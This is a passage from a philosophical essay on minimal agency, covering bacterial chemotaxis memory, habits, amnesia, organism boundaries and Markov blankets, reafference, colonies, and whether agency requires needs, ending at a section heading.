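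The comparison depends on a fast process and a slow one. When an attractant binds to a receptor in the cell's membrane, the motors quickly become less likely to turn clockwise. An enzyme then gradually cancels this effect by attaching small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the inner part of the receptor. When the concentration falls, another enzyme removes the tags. The number of tags lags behind the concentration, so it records what the concentration was a few seconds ago. Segall and colleagues also tested mutants with defects in both enzymes. These cells responded to the concentration over the last second much as normal cells do, but they did not compare it with the concentration in the seconds before. After a small step in concentration, they did not return to their usual behaviour over periods of up to 12 seconds.

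A simplified version of the comparison is

D = c₀ − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3

where c₀ is the average concentration during the last second, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the averages for the three seconds before that, with c₃ the earliest. The concentrations below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Situation | c₃ | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ | D | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming up a gradient | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | +2 | Tends to go on swimming, because a tumble is less likely |
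| Swimming where sugar is plentiful everywhere | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Tumbles with the usual probability |
| Swimming down a gentle gradient | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | −2 | Tumbles with the usual probability |
| Sudden drop in a laboratory | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | −45 | Tumbles almost at once |

The cell does not respond to a gentle fall in attractant. Berg describes an experiment in which an enzyme slowly produced an attractant throughout a solution, and the cells' runs became longer whichever way they were swimming. When an enzyme slowly destroyed the attractant, the runs stayed the same length. Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist" because it prolongs good runs but does not shorten bad ones. Abrupt drops like the one in the last row do not occur in the wild, because diffusion smooths them out.

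A cell heading the wrong way will still probably tumble soon. If runs last one second on average, the chance of a run continuing for another second is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If a difference of +2 doubles the average to two seconds (another invented figure), the chance rises to about 61%. A modest bias of this kind is enough to carry the cell towards food. In simulations that Berg reports, cells climbed a gradient at about 8% of their swimming speed.

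The memory is short because collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds. Averaging over a longer period would give a more accurate measurement, but the older readings would concern a direction in which the cell is no longer travelling. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* derives a curve very like the measured one from two conflicting demands, on how the cells move at first and on how strongly they eventually gather where the attractant is most concentrated.

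The methyl groups are a memory in a limited sense. They carry information about the past that influences the cell's swimming for about four seconds, but they do not record where the sugar was or what the cell did.

### Habits, associations, episodes and plans

A habit can last for decades, but the trace behind it may fade unless something renews it. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a path across grass. Walkers wear down the grass and the bare strip attracts more walkers, so the path lasts as long as enough people use it. On their account, a habit also sustains itself, because each performance strengthens the mechanism that produces the next.

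They built this idea into the controller of a simulated robot. The robot's sensor readings and motor settings together define its state at any moment. As the state changes, the controller leaves markers that record which way it was changing. When the robot comes close to an earlier state, the nearby markers push its motors to change as they did before and draw it towards familiar states. The influence of each marker depends on its weight, *w*, which changes according to the equation

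dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here *d* is 1 when the robot's state exactly matches the marker's and close to 0 when the two are far apart. A marker fades steadily if the robot never revisits it and grows stronger if the robot matches it exactly more than a tenth of the time.

In one experiment, a training program moved the robot back and forth in front of a light for 20 units of time. When the new controller took over, the robot kept oscillating at about the same distance from the light, and it returned to this movement after the experimenters moved it elsewhere. Other robots learned to approach or avoid the light, and kept doing so long after the markers would have lost most of their influence if they had not been renewed. Some robots developed habits without training, from a controller that started with 5,000 random markers.

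In this model, the traces make the pattern repeat, and each repetition helps maintain the traces. That is very close to a recurrent pattern of action supported by memory. The habit preserves itself, but oscillating in front of a light does not help the robot last longer, and Egbert and Barandiaran deliberately left out any separate reward for useful behaviour. People's habits can also harm them, as nail-biting does. So a pattern can recur with the support of memory without helping the robot or person survive.

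Through associative learning, a honeybee that has tasted sugar just after smelling a scent will extend its tongue when it next smells that scent, before any sugar arrives. Some biologists take the more complex forms of associative learning as a marker of consciousness. Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, argues that simple conditioning is not enough for agency, which requires memories that an animal can store and recall. An animal needs information about when and how to depart from its preset behaviour, or the change would help only by chance, and at least some of this information must come from its own life. However, Lacalli uses "agency" to mean the ability to alter a preset sequence of reflexes, and equates it with volition, so the argument leaves open whether *E. coli*, whose ways of responding come from natural selection, is an agent in a broader sense.

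Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past. A patient known as H.M. largely lost the ability to form such memories in 1953, when a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner later asked him to draw a line between the double outlines of a star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days of practice, though he didn't consciously remember having done the task before. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968), a follow-up 14 years after the operation, reported that he could learn new motor skills and showed some perceptual learning.

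H.M. was plainly acting when he traced the star, since he followed Milner's instructions and tried to keep his pencil between the lines. So an agent can act intentionally without remembering earlier attempts, even if the action succeeds only because of them. But H.M. still had other kinds of memory, so his case doesn't show that action requires none. According to *The Nature of Amnesia*, a summary of research on him, he could hold information for about 30 seconds, long enough to keep a simple instruction in mind. He also retained the tracing skill, and he still knew English and much else that he had learned before the operation. He even formed some new memories of places. He could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the operation, presumably because he had walked through it thousands of times.

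Plans require people to remember what they have decided to do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that deciding to do something later is different from wanting to do it or predicting that one will. Someone who decides on Monday to visit a friend on Friday normally treats the question as settled, works out how to get there and turns down conflicting invitations. Plans can guide people like this only if they are fairly stable, because someone who reconsidered the visit every hour would gain little from having decided. Bratman thought that people need plans because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later ones.

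H.M. could hardly have kept a plan for Friday in mind without a written reminder. This would have limited what he could do, but he would still have been an agent. Bratman himself recognised that many creatures act purposefully without making plans.

### Could something act without memory or repetition?

Agency does not seem to require even a fading trace like the one in *E. coli*. Suppose a cell is large and slow enough to compare the concentrations at its two ends, and always turns towards the richer side. It produces its own parts and has to find food to survive, but it keeps no record of earlier concentrations. One movement affects the next only by changing where the cell is. This cell would satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition, and it would be arbitrary to say that *E. coli* acts while this cell does not.

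The imagined cell has a memory only if any lasting effect of the past counts as one. Its present state depends on its past, as does that of the simulated protocell whose metabolism controlled its swimming. But all physical things have memory in this sense, including a car dented in a collision, so requiring it for agency excludes nothing. Requiring a distinct trace that helps to guide behaviour would exclude the cell, which seems to be an agent.

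More demanding definitions of agency can give memory a larger role. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probability. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The exercise is worth 5 points and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 in dry weather. If the chance of rain is 80%, the expected utility of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. Comparing the two requires at least short-term memory, because the person has to keep the same information about the world available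 while considering each option.

Adlam and colleagues distinguish agents of this kind from simpler ones, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits something. They argue that no realistic agent could handle a complicated environment just by looking up the right response to each situation, because the list of situations would be too long. This is a good reason to think that flexible deliberation needs a model. But they say that there are other concepts of agency, and that they chose theirs to study the kind people exercise in everyday decisions. The imagined cell doesn't deliberate, so it can be an agent in the simpler sense without a model.

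Repetition may not be necessary either. Suppose a cell forms by chance, turns once towards food and dies a second later. It has no recurrent pattern of action, but the turn could still be an action. Barandiaran and colleagues count a dive off a cliff as an action without asking whether the diver has dived before.

A defender of the definition could reply that a single movement counts as an action only if it comes from a capacity that could be used again. If the cell had lived, it would have turned towards food again, and if the food had been on the other side, it would have turned the other way. Neither would have been true if a current had spun it round. This explains well how the turn differs from an accident, but it replaces the claim that agents *do* act recurrently with the claim that they *could*. A cell can have a capacity that it uses only once, just as a glass can be fragile without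 ever breaking.

Even requiring an action to be "repeatable" may be too strict. When a honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting usually stays in the skin and the bee dies. It cannot sting again, but stinging is still something it did. It would also have stung a different intruder, and it would probably not have stung if nothing had disturbed it. Agency seems to depend on whether behaviour would vary appropriately with circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. Repetition is valuable evidence of this, because an observer can seldom infer from one movement what the agent would have done otherwise.

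An exact duplicate of a person would have the person's capacities but no past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp, destroyed him as he stood nearby, and by coincidence turned the tree into a physical copy of him. The copy goes home, returns his friends' greetings and seems to write philosophy. It seems to remember his childhood, but these are not real memories if remembering an event requires having experienced it. If agency required earlier actions or real memories, the copy would not be acting when it first opened Davidson's front door, even though it would reach for the handle and adjust its grip just as he would have.

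Davidson denied that the copy would have any thoughts, because it had no past contact with the things its words seemed to be about. By his definition of action, the copy would not act either, at least at first. He may have been right about thought, since it is hard to say whether the copy could think about Davidson's mother, whom it has never met. But agency in the survival-based sense does not require thoughts about anyone.

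If a copy of an *E. coli* cell formed by chance, its methyl groups would match a concentration it had never encountered. At first it would compare the current concentration with that one, and it might prolong a run for no good reason. Within a few seconds, its methyl groups would reflect its own history and it would swim like any other bacterium. It would be odd to say that it became an agent only then, because it had been regulating its swimming in the same way from the start. Intuitions about such improbable cases deserve limited weight, but the example does separate the structure that guides an action from the history that normally produces it. The copy would still have to exist for more than an instant to act.

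### Are recurrence and memory enough?

A thermostat switches the heating on and off repeatedly, and each switch affects the next by changing the temperature of the room. Suppose it also logs every temperature it measures. If nothing reads the log, the log does not support the thermostat's behaviour. But an engineer could easily program the thermostat to use the log to calculate how long the house takes to warm up on a cold morning. If the house takes 40 minutes, the thermostat would turn on the boiler 40 minutes before the owner gets up. Its memory would then support a recurrent pattern of behaviour.

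The log doesn't affect whether the thermostat is an agent. In the broad sense common in robotics, the thermostat was already an agent before it had a log. It is not an agent on the survival-based definition, because heating the house does not help the thermostat continue to exist.

Recurrence and memory can also occur together without a designer. A river cuts a channel, and the channel then guides the water that deepens it. Egbert and Barandiaran offer this as another analogy for their controller. The water keeps flowing, earlier floods affect later ones, and the shape of the ground can preserve their effects for thousands of years. But a river does not act, and it isn't even clear what the agent would be, since the water, the channel and the surrounding slopes all help produce the flow, and where the river ends is partly a matter of convention.

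## How does an agent come to be distinct from its surroundings?

Under the survival-based definition, an agent, unlike a river, must be distinct from its surroundings. It could be distinct in three ways, which require very different abilities.

An agent can *maintain a boundary* between itself and its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it replaces molecules that its membrane loses. Its control system can also *register a difference* between its own effects and the world's, which is why a room doesn't seem to move when a person looks from left to right, even though its image sweeps across the retina. Finally, an agent can have a *concept of itself*. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the one making the mess. His skin already separated him from the shelves, and his brain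 already distinguished his own steps from movements of the floor, but he had lacked the thought that he was the shopper he was looking for.

### Does the boundary need an observer?

In the 1968 essay that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas compared organisms with artefacts. A clock with a new spring is still the same clock because its owners remember it and keep treating it as one thing. Its identity depends on people, who must already have identities of their own. Jonas concluded that a living thing's identity, by contrast, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

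Barandiaran and colleagues turn this into a regress argument. Suppose an agent is separate from its environment only because an observer treats it as separate. The observer is also an agent, so it needs a second observer to separate it from its own environment, the second needs a third, and so on without end. To avoid the regress, we have to accept that some agents are individuals without an observer making them so. This doesn't make them self-sufficient, and Barandiaran and colleagues add that an organism's identity always develops within a web of relations to other things.

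The regress does not show which agents are individuals in their own right. It could be true even if human observers were individuals and bacteria were not. To show that bacteria are individuals too, we need a fact about bacteria themselves, such as the way they produce their membranes.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on how we choose to measure it. They work on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards, and they start from a version of the 2009 definition. They argue that anyone applying it must first choose a frame of reference, which fixes where the system's boundary lies, which variables could count as causes of its behaviour, what counts as really having a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They regard each of these choices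 as arbitrary.

One example of the boundary between agent and environment comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When someone uses a stick, we can treat it as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, we could count the whole network as the agent, or count only its last few layers and treat the rest as environment. The best policy for the agent can change with where we draw the boundary. Goals depend on a similar choice. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees", so we need some further principle to rule that description out.

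The regress argument doesn't refute this view. In physics, a frame of reference doesn't need an observer. A car moves at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road whether or not anyone is measuring, and agency could likewise be relative to a frame that nobody has adopted. Being relative to a frame also doesn't make agency arbitrary. Abel and colleagues show that many boundaries are plausible, not that all are equally good. If the person with the stick stops eating, her skin and liver will eventually fail, but the stick won't be affected. Her body also repairs its own cuts, whereas somebody has to sand a scratch out of the stick. These differences favour a boundary at the skin, at least if the question is what keeps itself going.

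Abel and colleagues could reply that asking that question already means choosing a frame. In a sense it does, but every question requires settling what its words mean, and the answer can still be a matter of fact. Their view is more convincing for programs and thermostats, which have no self-maintaining process that favours one boundary over another. They acknowledge that they have not formally proved their claim and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

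Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, offer a way to separate facts about a system from an observer's description of it. Physicists often group detailed states and ignore the differences between them. Temperature, for instance, summarises the motion of many molecules. Horibe and Suzuki argue that some systems do their own grouping. The proteins in a cell's signalling network could combine in a vast number of ways, but the network responds only to certain features of these combinations, and its response constrains what the molecules do next. An observer can group the same molecules differently, but doing so doesn't affect the cell.

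Horibe and Suzuki apply this to a range of cases. One can describe a stone rolling downhill as minimising its energy, but nothing in the stone corresponds to the description. *Braitenberg vehicles*, imaginary machines with a few wires running from light sensors to motors, seem to like or fear the light, but Horibe and Suzuki consider this purpose illusory. They hold that large neural networks group their inputs and use the results to guide their behaviour, but that designers set the objectives. A bacterium qualifies as a minimal agent because its organisation serves its own upkeep, and human beings are at the far end of the spectrum.

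The distinction helps against Abel and colleagues, because which differences a cell's chemistry responds to is a fact about the cell. The evidence that bacteria set their own rules is weaker. Horibe and Suzuki point out that *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, which prepares it for a fall in oxygen. They add that this link weakens when experimenters reverse the usual pattern. But it weakens because the population evolves over many generations, which doesn't require any individual cell to revise anything. Horibe and Suzuki also concede that their proposed measures of a system's internal organisation are external descriptions.

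### Can statistics find the boundary?

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's internal states statistically independent of external ones:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Here p stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for a tool that simplifies calculations. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with the example of a burglar alarm that responds to movement but can also be set off by a power surge. If a neighbour, Gloria, hears the alarm, she phones the owner.

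Invented numbers can illustrate the formula. Over 1,000 nights, something moves in the house on 100, and the alarm sounds on 90 of these. Power surges set it off on 90 of the other 900. Gloria phones on 80% of the nights when the alarm sounds and, for unrelated reasons, on 10% of the nights when it doesn't. If the owner knows only whether something moved, the chance of a call is 73% with movement and 17% without. If the owner knows that the alarm is sounding, the chance of movement is 50%, since something moved on 90 of the 180 alarm nights, and the chance of a call is 80% whatever set the alarm off. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, as the formula requires. Finding out whether anything moved would no longer help the owner predict the call, so the alarm is a Markov blanket between the call and the movement.

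In a larger network, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes matter because they are alternative explanations for the same effects. If the alarm is sounding, learning of a power surge makes it less likely that anything moved.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the idea a much bigger role. His *free energy principle* holds, roughly, that living things persist by keeping their sensory input close to what their internal states predict. In a 2013 paper, "Life as we know it", he simulated a soup of particles that attracted and repelled one another at short range. He picked out the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and traced their Markov blanket. He classed blanket particles as sensory if external particles influenced them directly, and as active otherwise. The sensory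 and active particles formed a ring around the internal ones, much like a cell membrane. Later writers went further and described Markov blankets as the boundaries of organisms and minds, or treated anything with a blanket as a rudimentary agent.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the world. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary in the world a "Friston blanket", and argue that the success of the first does not establish that the second exists. The ring in Friston's simulation is unsurprising, since the particles were dense and affected only their neighbours. It also depended on modelling choices. Friston counted electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the simulation's mechanical forces, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different network.

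Their main counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a command from a patient's brain or a tap from a doctor's hammer can make neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kick. If we take the brain's command as the internal state, the firing of the spinal neurons is its effect, and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's Markov blanket, though it is not part of the patient's body or senses.

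The position of the blanket changes with the amount of detail in the model. One could object that the model is too crude, because the hammer really hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. But adding these steps moves the blanket so that it no longer includes the hammer, and we could go on adding steps until only the chemicals at the nearest synapse were left in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the position of a blanket depends partly on the purpose of the model, so we cannot tell where an agent ends just by finding one.

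Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning against treating a useful tool as a real boundary, but argue that interpretations of blankets lie on a continuum between tool and boundary. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) takes the criticism further, arguing that even if we accepted Friston blankets, they would not achieve what their supporters want.

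A well-tested model could still provide evidence of a boundary. If changes outside a cell affect its interior only through its membrane, a good model of the cell should show this. But the statistical pattern exists because of the membrane. The formula alone is far too permissive, since it also holds of an alarm and a telephone call. For the same reason, using it to argue that a system feels requires further premises.

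### How does an animal distinguish its own effects from the world's?

A fly that turns right sees its surroundings sweep to the left, as it would if the surroundings themselves had turned left. *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) is the classic account of how animals deal with this. *Reafference* is sensory input that an animal's own movement causes, and *exafference* is input that the world causes. Physiologists had usually started with a stimulus and asked what movement it produced. In a passage that Hoffmann (2018) quotes, von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed starting with the movement and asking what the nervous system does with the resulting input.

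Von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied the hoverfly *Eristalis*. When a striped cylinder turns around this fly, the fly reflexively turns with it. The fly can also turn by itself in a stationary cylinder, even though the stripes then sweep across its eyes and should trigger the same reflex, turning it back. To test whether the fly's nervous system switches the reflex off whenever the fly moves, they twisted its head through 180 degrees, which swapped its eyes and reversed the direction in which it saw things move. If the reflex were off during the fly's own movements, the twisted head should not have affected them. Instead, the fly went round and round.

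They proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, the *efference copy*, and uses it to cancel the input that the movement should cause. The table uses an invented speed and gives values in degrees per second, with movement to the right as positive.

| What happens | Motion seen | Motion expected | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fly turns right | −50 | −50 | 0 | It completes the turn |
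| Cylinder turns right around a normal fly | +50 | 0 | +50 | It turns right, with the cylinder |
| Fly with a twisted head turns right | +50 | −50 | +100 | It turns further right, and keeps circling |
| Cylinder turns right around a fly with a twisted head | −50 | 0 | −50 | It turns left, against the cylinder |

The neurobiologist Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion in the same year from fish that swam in circles after he surgically rotated one of their eyes. He suggested that when the brain signals a movement, it also sends a *corollary discharge* to the visual centres to compensate for the expected shift of the image.

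The circling fly doesn't prove that there is a copy of the command, as Mittelstaedt pointed out a year later. Without a copy, a twisted head would still make the reflex push the fly further in the direction it was already turning, and a normal fly could still turn if its command were strong enough to overcome the reflex. The experiment shows that the reflex stays on, but not what allows the fly to override it. Better evidence came from later work on the fly's visual cells. According to Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, a copy of the command suppresses the cells' response to a voluntary turn.

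Simply subtracting the command would not always work. A fish has sensors along its sides that detect the flow of water. After it stops beating its tail, it glides, and water still flows past them. Its nervous system can keep suppressing the sensors' signals through the glide, though the muscles are no longer receiving commands. It must therefore allow for the *consequences* of a movement, which depend on the fish's body and on the water.

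Jékely and colleagues argue that corollary discharge evolved late, and that animals used reafference long before they had a special mechanism for cancelling it. A sponge has no nervous system, but it pumps water through its body to feed. Cells near the outlet seem to sense when the flow drops, which can mean that debris has clogged the canals, and the sponge then contracts to expel it. The sponge is using sensory input that depends on its own pumping. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* avoids some reafference through the shape of its body. Some of its flow sensors are at a point on the tip of its head where the water stays still relative to the larva as it swims. Its own swimming hardly affects these sensors, which probably makes them better at detecting currents from elsewhere.

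On their account, links of this kind between acting and sensing helped turn a mass of cells into a single animal. An animal has what they call a *body-self* if its movements, senses and physical form work together so that it can sense and act as one unit. A body-self comes in degrees and does not require a brain. They say single cells have a simpler kind of selfhood, because one membrane encloses the whole cell and the cell coordinates its activity inside that membrane.

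*E. coli* shows that an agent need not be able to tell its own effects from the world's. As Jékely and colleagues note, the bacterium uses its own movement to find out whether there is a gradient. But in the experiment that Berg described, the cells also prolonged their runs when an enzyme was raising the concentration everywhere. Their response did not distinguish this rise from one caused by their own swimming. If agency required this distinction, the bacterium would not be an agent. The 2009 definition requires only that there be a difference between what the cell does and what happens to it, not that the cell detect it.

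*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* argues that an organism has felt sensations only if it has specialised sensors and effectors and a copy of the motor command that can modify the signals from its sensors. The smallest circuit that would do this has a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and one neuron between them. If this is right, bacteria act without feeling anything, and the claim that every agent is conscious is false. But it is hard to see why comparing two signals should produce a feeling. An engineer can program a robot to subtract the expected effects of its own movement from its camera's input, and few people would take the subtraction alone as evidence that the robot feels. In people, the same process often prevents an experience, such as seeing the room lurch whenever the eyes move.

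### Does an agent need a concept of itself?

Some kinds of action require more than cancelling expected input. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) distinguishes learning by observation from learning by intervention. Someone who notices that a lamp tends to be on when a switch is down observes a correlation. Flipping the switch can show them that it controls the lamp, but only if they attribute the flip to themselves and not to the wiring. The commentary argues that this requires representing one's own boundary and one's relation to the world, and therefore places the Markov blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

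This is a plausible account of how people work out the effects of their actions, but it concerns a boundary that the agent *represents*. A cell can have a membrane without representing it. An agent can also represent a boundary without having a full concept of itself. A robot arm's program may store the arm's position so that it doesn't treat the arm as an obstacle, and this works even if the robot can't think "that is me".

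A concept of oneself is more closely connected with consciousness, at least in human beings, whose thoughts about themselves are often conscious. But agency doesn't require such a concept. An infant reaches for a toy before it can recognise itself in a mirror, and Perry was pushing his trolley and looking for the culprit before he thought of himself as the culprit. Most of the agents whose consciousness is in doubt lack a concept of themselves, so even if every creature that has one were conscious, that wouldn't settle whether these agents are.

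### Colonies, slime moulds and microbes

Some living things have boundaries much less clear than the membrane of *E. coli*. An ant colony has no skin, but its members recognise one another by scent and usually attack ants from elsewhere. The queen lays the eggs, the workers feed her and the larvae, and the colony outlives almost all of its workers. It is therefore a network of interdependent processes, as the 2009 definition requires, and Barandiaran and colleagues say their concept is open enough to cover collectives. The colony also adjusts its behaviour to its own needs. In some harvester ants, the rate at which foragers leave the nest depends on how quickly others return with seeds.

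The ants are agents too, since each has a metabolism and finds its own way. The definition allows one agent to be part of another. Jékely and colleagues similarly allow that selfhood can be divided between a colony and its members in colonial animals whose members are physically joined. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, looks like one jellyfish but consists of many connected animals, some of which catch prey while others digest it or reproduce.

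The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can grow larger than a hand. If someone cuts it in half, each half seals itself and crawls away, and two pieces can later merge. At any moment, each piece has a membrane and moves as a unit, so we can say what is acting, but it is much harder to say whether either half is the same individual as before. This may be partly a matter of convention, as it is with Jonas's artefacts, but the definition only needs an agent to be distinct while it acts. *Physarum* also tends to avoid places where it has left slime, which keeps it from searching them again, but it could do so by reacting to a chemical, without registering that the slime is its own.

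Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live separately while food is plentiful. When they starve, thousands gather into a slug that crawls to a better place. There, roughly a fifth of them die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores on top of it. The slug's crawling helps the group survive, but not the cells that will form the stalk. Whether an action serves survival therefore depends on which individual we are asking about.

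Microbes that live inside an animal make it harder to say where the animal ends. Aphids feed on plant sap, which lacks some of the amino acids they need. *Buchnera* bacteria, which live inside special aphid cells, make the missing ones and cannot live anywhere else. If mutual dependence determines what belongs to an individual, the bacteria are part of the aphid, even though they have their own membranes and genes. Human gut bacteria are a less clear case because, although they help with digestion, many can live elsewhere, and mice can survive without any microbes if their keepers protect them from infection. Dependence comes in degrees, so a boundary based on it will sometimes be vague.

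Abel and colleagues could use these cases to argue that we choose where an agent's boundary lies. We might count the aphid and its bacteria as one agent for some purposes and as many for others. This causes little trouble if agency is only a matter of how a system is organised. It is much harder to accept if every agent is conscious, because the number of agents in an aphid would then affect how many subjects of experience it contains. Whether something is in pain doesn't seem to depend on anyone's frame of reference. So anyone who believes that every agent is conscious has to hold either that agents have boundaries independent of any frame, or that whether a feeling exists can depend on how we divide up the world.

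## Can there be agency without need?

Under the survival-based definition, an agent's actions also serve the agent's own survival. The Need premise is weaker. It requires only that every agent *has* needs, and it allows for actions that do nothing to meet them. These needs are organismic, whether or not the agent feels them.

### Whose goal is it?

A chess program gives each position a score and chooses moves that lead to high ones. If its programmer reversed the sign of the score, the program would play to lose its queen as systematically as it had played to protect it, and it would be no worse off. By contrast, a bacterium whose receptors worked backwards would swim away from its food and starve.

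The best argument for the Need premise starts from this difference and runs as follows. An agent pursues goals, and if a goal is the agent's own, missing it must be a failure for the agent, not just for someone using or watching it. A system can fail in this sense only if it has something to lose, and what it has to lose is whatever it requires to keep going. So a system with goals of its own must have needs. A system without needs can still behave as if it had goals, but only because someone else has assigned them.

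In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) defends the part of this argument about norms, which holds that the standard by which a system succeeds or fails has to come from its own organisation, not from an observer or a designer.

Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, draw a similar line between *reward* and *concern*. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that a learning procedure uses to adjust behaviour, and it need not help keep the system going. A concern reflects some vulnerability in the system's own organisation. For a variable in a machine to count as a concern, Yin and Wu would want it to help keep the system working, constrain what the system does in several areas, leave the system vulnerable when the variable is disturbed, and change with the system's history. Naming the variable "energy" or "pain" is not enough. Even if a variable met all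 these conditions, they would leave open whether the system experiences anything.

Whether there can be agency without need depends largely on what makes a goal one's own. A goal can be one's own even if it came from outside. A soldier who holds a bridge on her officer's orders is still acting, and natural selection supplied the receptors that send *E. coli* towards sugar. Someone who thinks agency requires need can reply that the soldier obeys out of loyalty or fear, and that the bacterium will die if it keeps failing, whereas the chess program has no such stake.

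But one could also say that a goal belongs to whatever system it guides. On this view, a system has a goal of its own if it selects its behaviour because of the likely results, and adjusts it when the results differ. The program therefore did have a goal, and the minus sign shows only that the goal is easy to replace. Similarly, brain injuries sometimes change what people want, and the new wants are still theirs. Both views count the soldier and the bacterium as agents, so better tests are cases in which a system has goals without needs, or needs without goals.

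### Salmon, bees and hunger strikers

A sockeye salmon stops eating when it leaves the sea for its home river. It swims upstream on its reserves of fat and muscle, spawns, and soon dies. The salmon has needs, so it is consistent with the Need premise, but it is a problem for the argument behind the premise. Spawning does nothing to keep the salmon alive, so if spawning is the salmon's own goal, something other than its need to survive must make it so.

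Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition explains part of the salmon's behaviour. It says that an action must maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. Steering round a rock or resting in slack water qualifies, because it keeps the salmon alive long enough to spawn, but the definition doesn't explain spawning itself. A defender can extend need to cover reproduction, so that a salmon that never spawns has failed to meet a need.

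However, a salmon's body lasts longer without reproduction. In 1961 O. H. Robertson reported that kokanee, a landlocked form of sockeye, could live years past the usual age of death if he castrated them young. The norm therefore can't come from what the fish must do to last. It seems to come from the fact that the fish's ancestors reproduced, but if the survival-based account relies on that, it loses what distinguished it from an account based on natural selection.

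A honeybee that dies after stinging a bear is a harder case for this reply, because worker bees seldom reproduce. The defender can say that the sting meets a need of the colony, which has to protect its honey and larvae. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea suggest that if some insect colonies are to some degree organisms, then the colony may be the agent in many behaviours, and a single insect may be mainly a part of it.

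It would be odd to call the bee an agent when it forages but only a part of the hive when it stings, since the same small brain steers it both times. Anyone who argues that every agent is conscious would also have to say that the hive has feelings. The alternative is to say that the bee stings to meet a need that is not its own, but then an agent's goals no longer depend on what the agent itself stands to lose.

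A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food she knows she needs. Yin and Wu use a milder example, someone who accepts hunger to keep a promise, to show that social standards can conflict with immediate biological advantage. Tomczyk makes a similar point about writing a book or voting in an election. These actions are hard to explain as ways of maintaining a body, so Tomczyk attributes them to the person, understood as a system at a higher level than the organism.

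In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed a version of this idea. Habits such as going to bed early, running before work and avoiding late parties can support one another and together form a way of life that lasts only as long as somebody keeps living it. They argue that because such a network of habits is precarious, it sets its own norms, much as a metabolism does, and these can conflict with the body's. If giving in would destroy the prisoner's way of life as a dissident, then her fast does meet a need, though not a bodily one.

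This reply is plausible for many commitments, but it greatly widens the meaning of "need". The simulated robot that kept oscillating in front of a light would need to oscillate, because its habit was self-sustaining, and nail-biters would need to bite their nails. If every pattern that would fade without repetition counts as a need, it is hard to name a lasting aim that isn't one, and the premise is nearly true by definition. The Consciousness premise also becomes much harder to defend, because it would imply that the simulated robot is conscious. Finally, the reply does not fit actions that are wholly out of character, such as a timid man running into a burning house to save a stranger, because no settled way of life seems to depend on them.

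A defender might say instead that the prisoner's aim derives from earlier needs. As a child she needed safety and other people's care, her sense of justice grew out of these needs, and the fast expresses it. This may be true, but a motive's origin does not show what sustains it now. The psychologist Gordon Allport illustrated this in 1937 with the example of a former sailor. He may have come to love the sea while earning his living on it, but he still longs for it when he no longer has to earn a living. If a past need is enough, the premise requires only that an agent have needs or have aims that trace back to something with needs. The chess program would meet this condition, because its aim traces back to a programmer who has needs.

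### A being that lacks nothing

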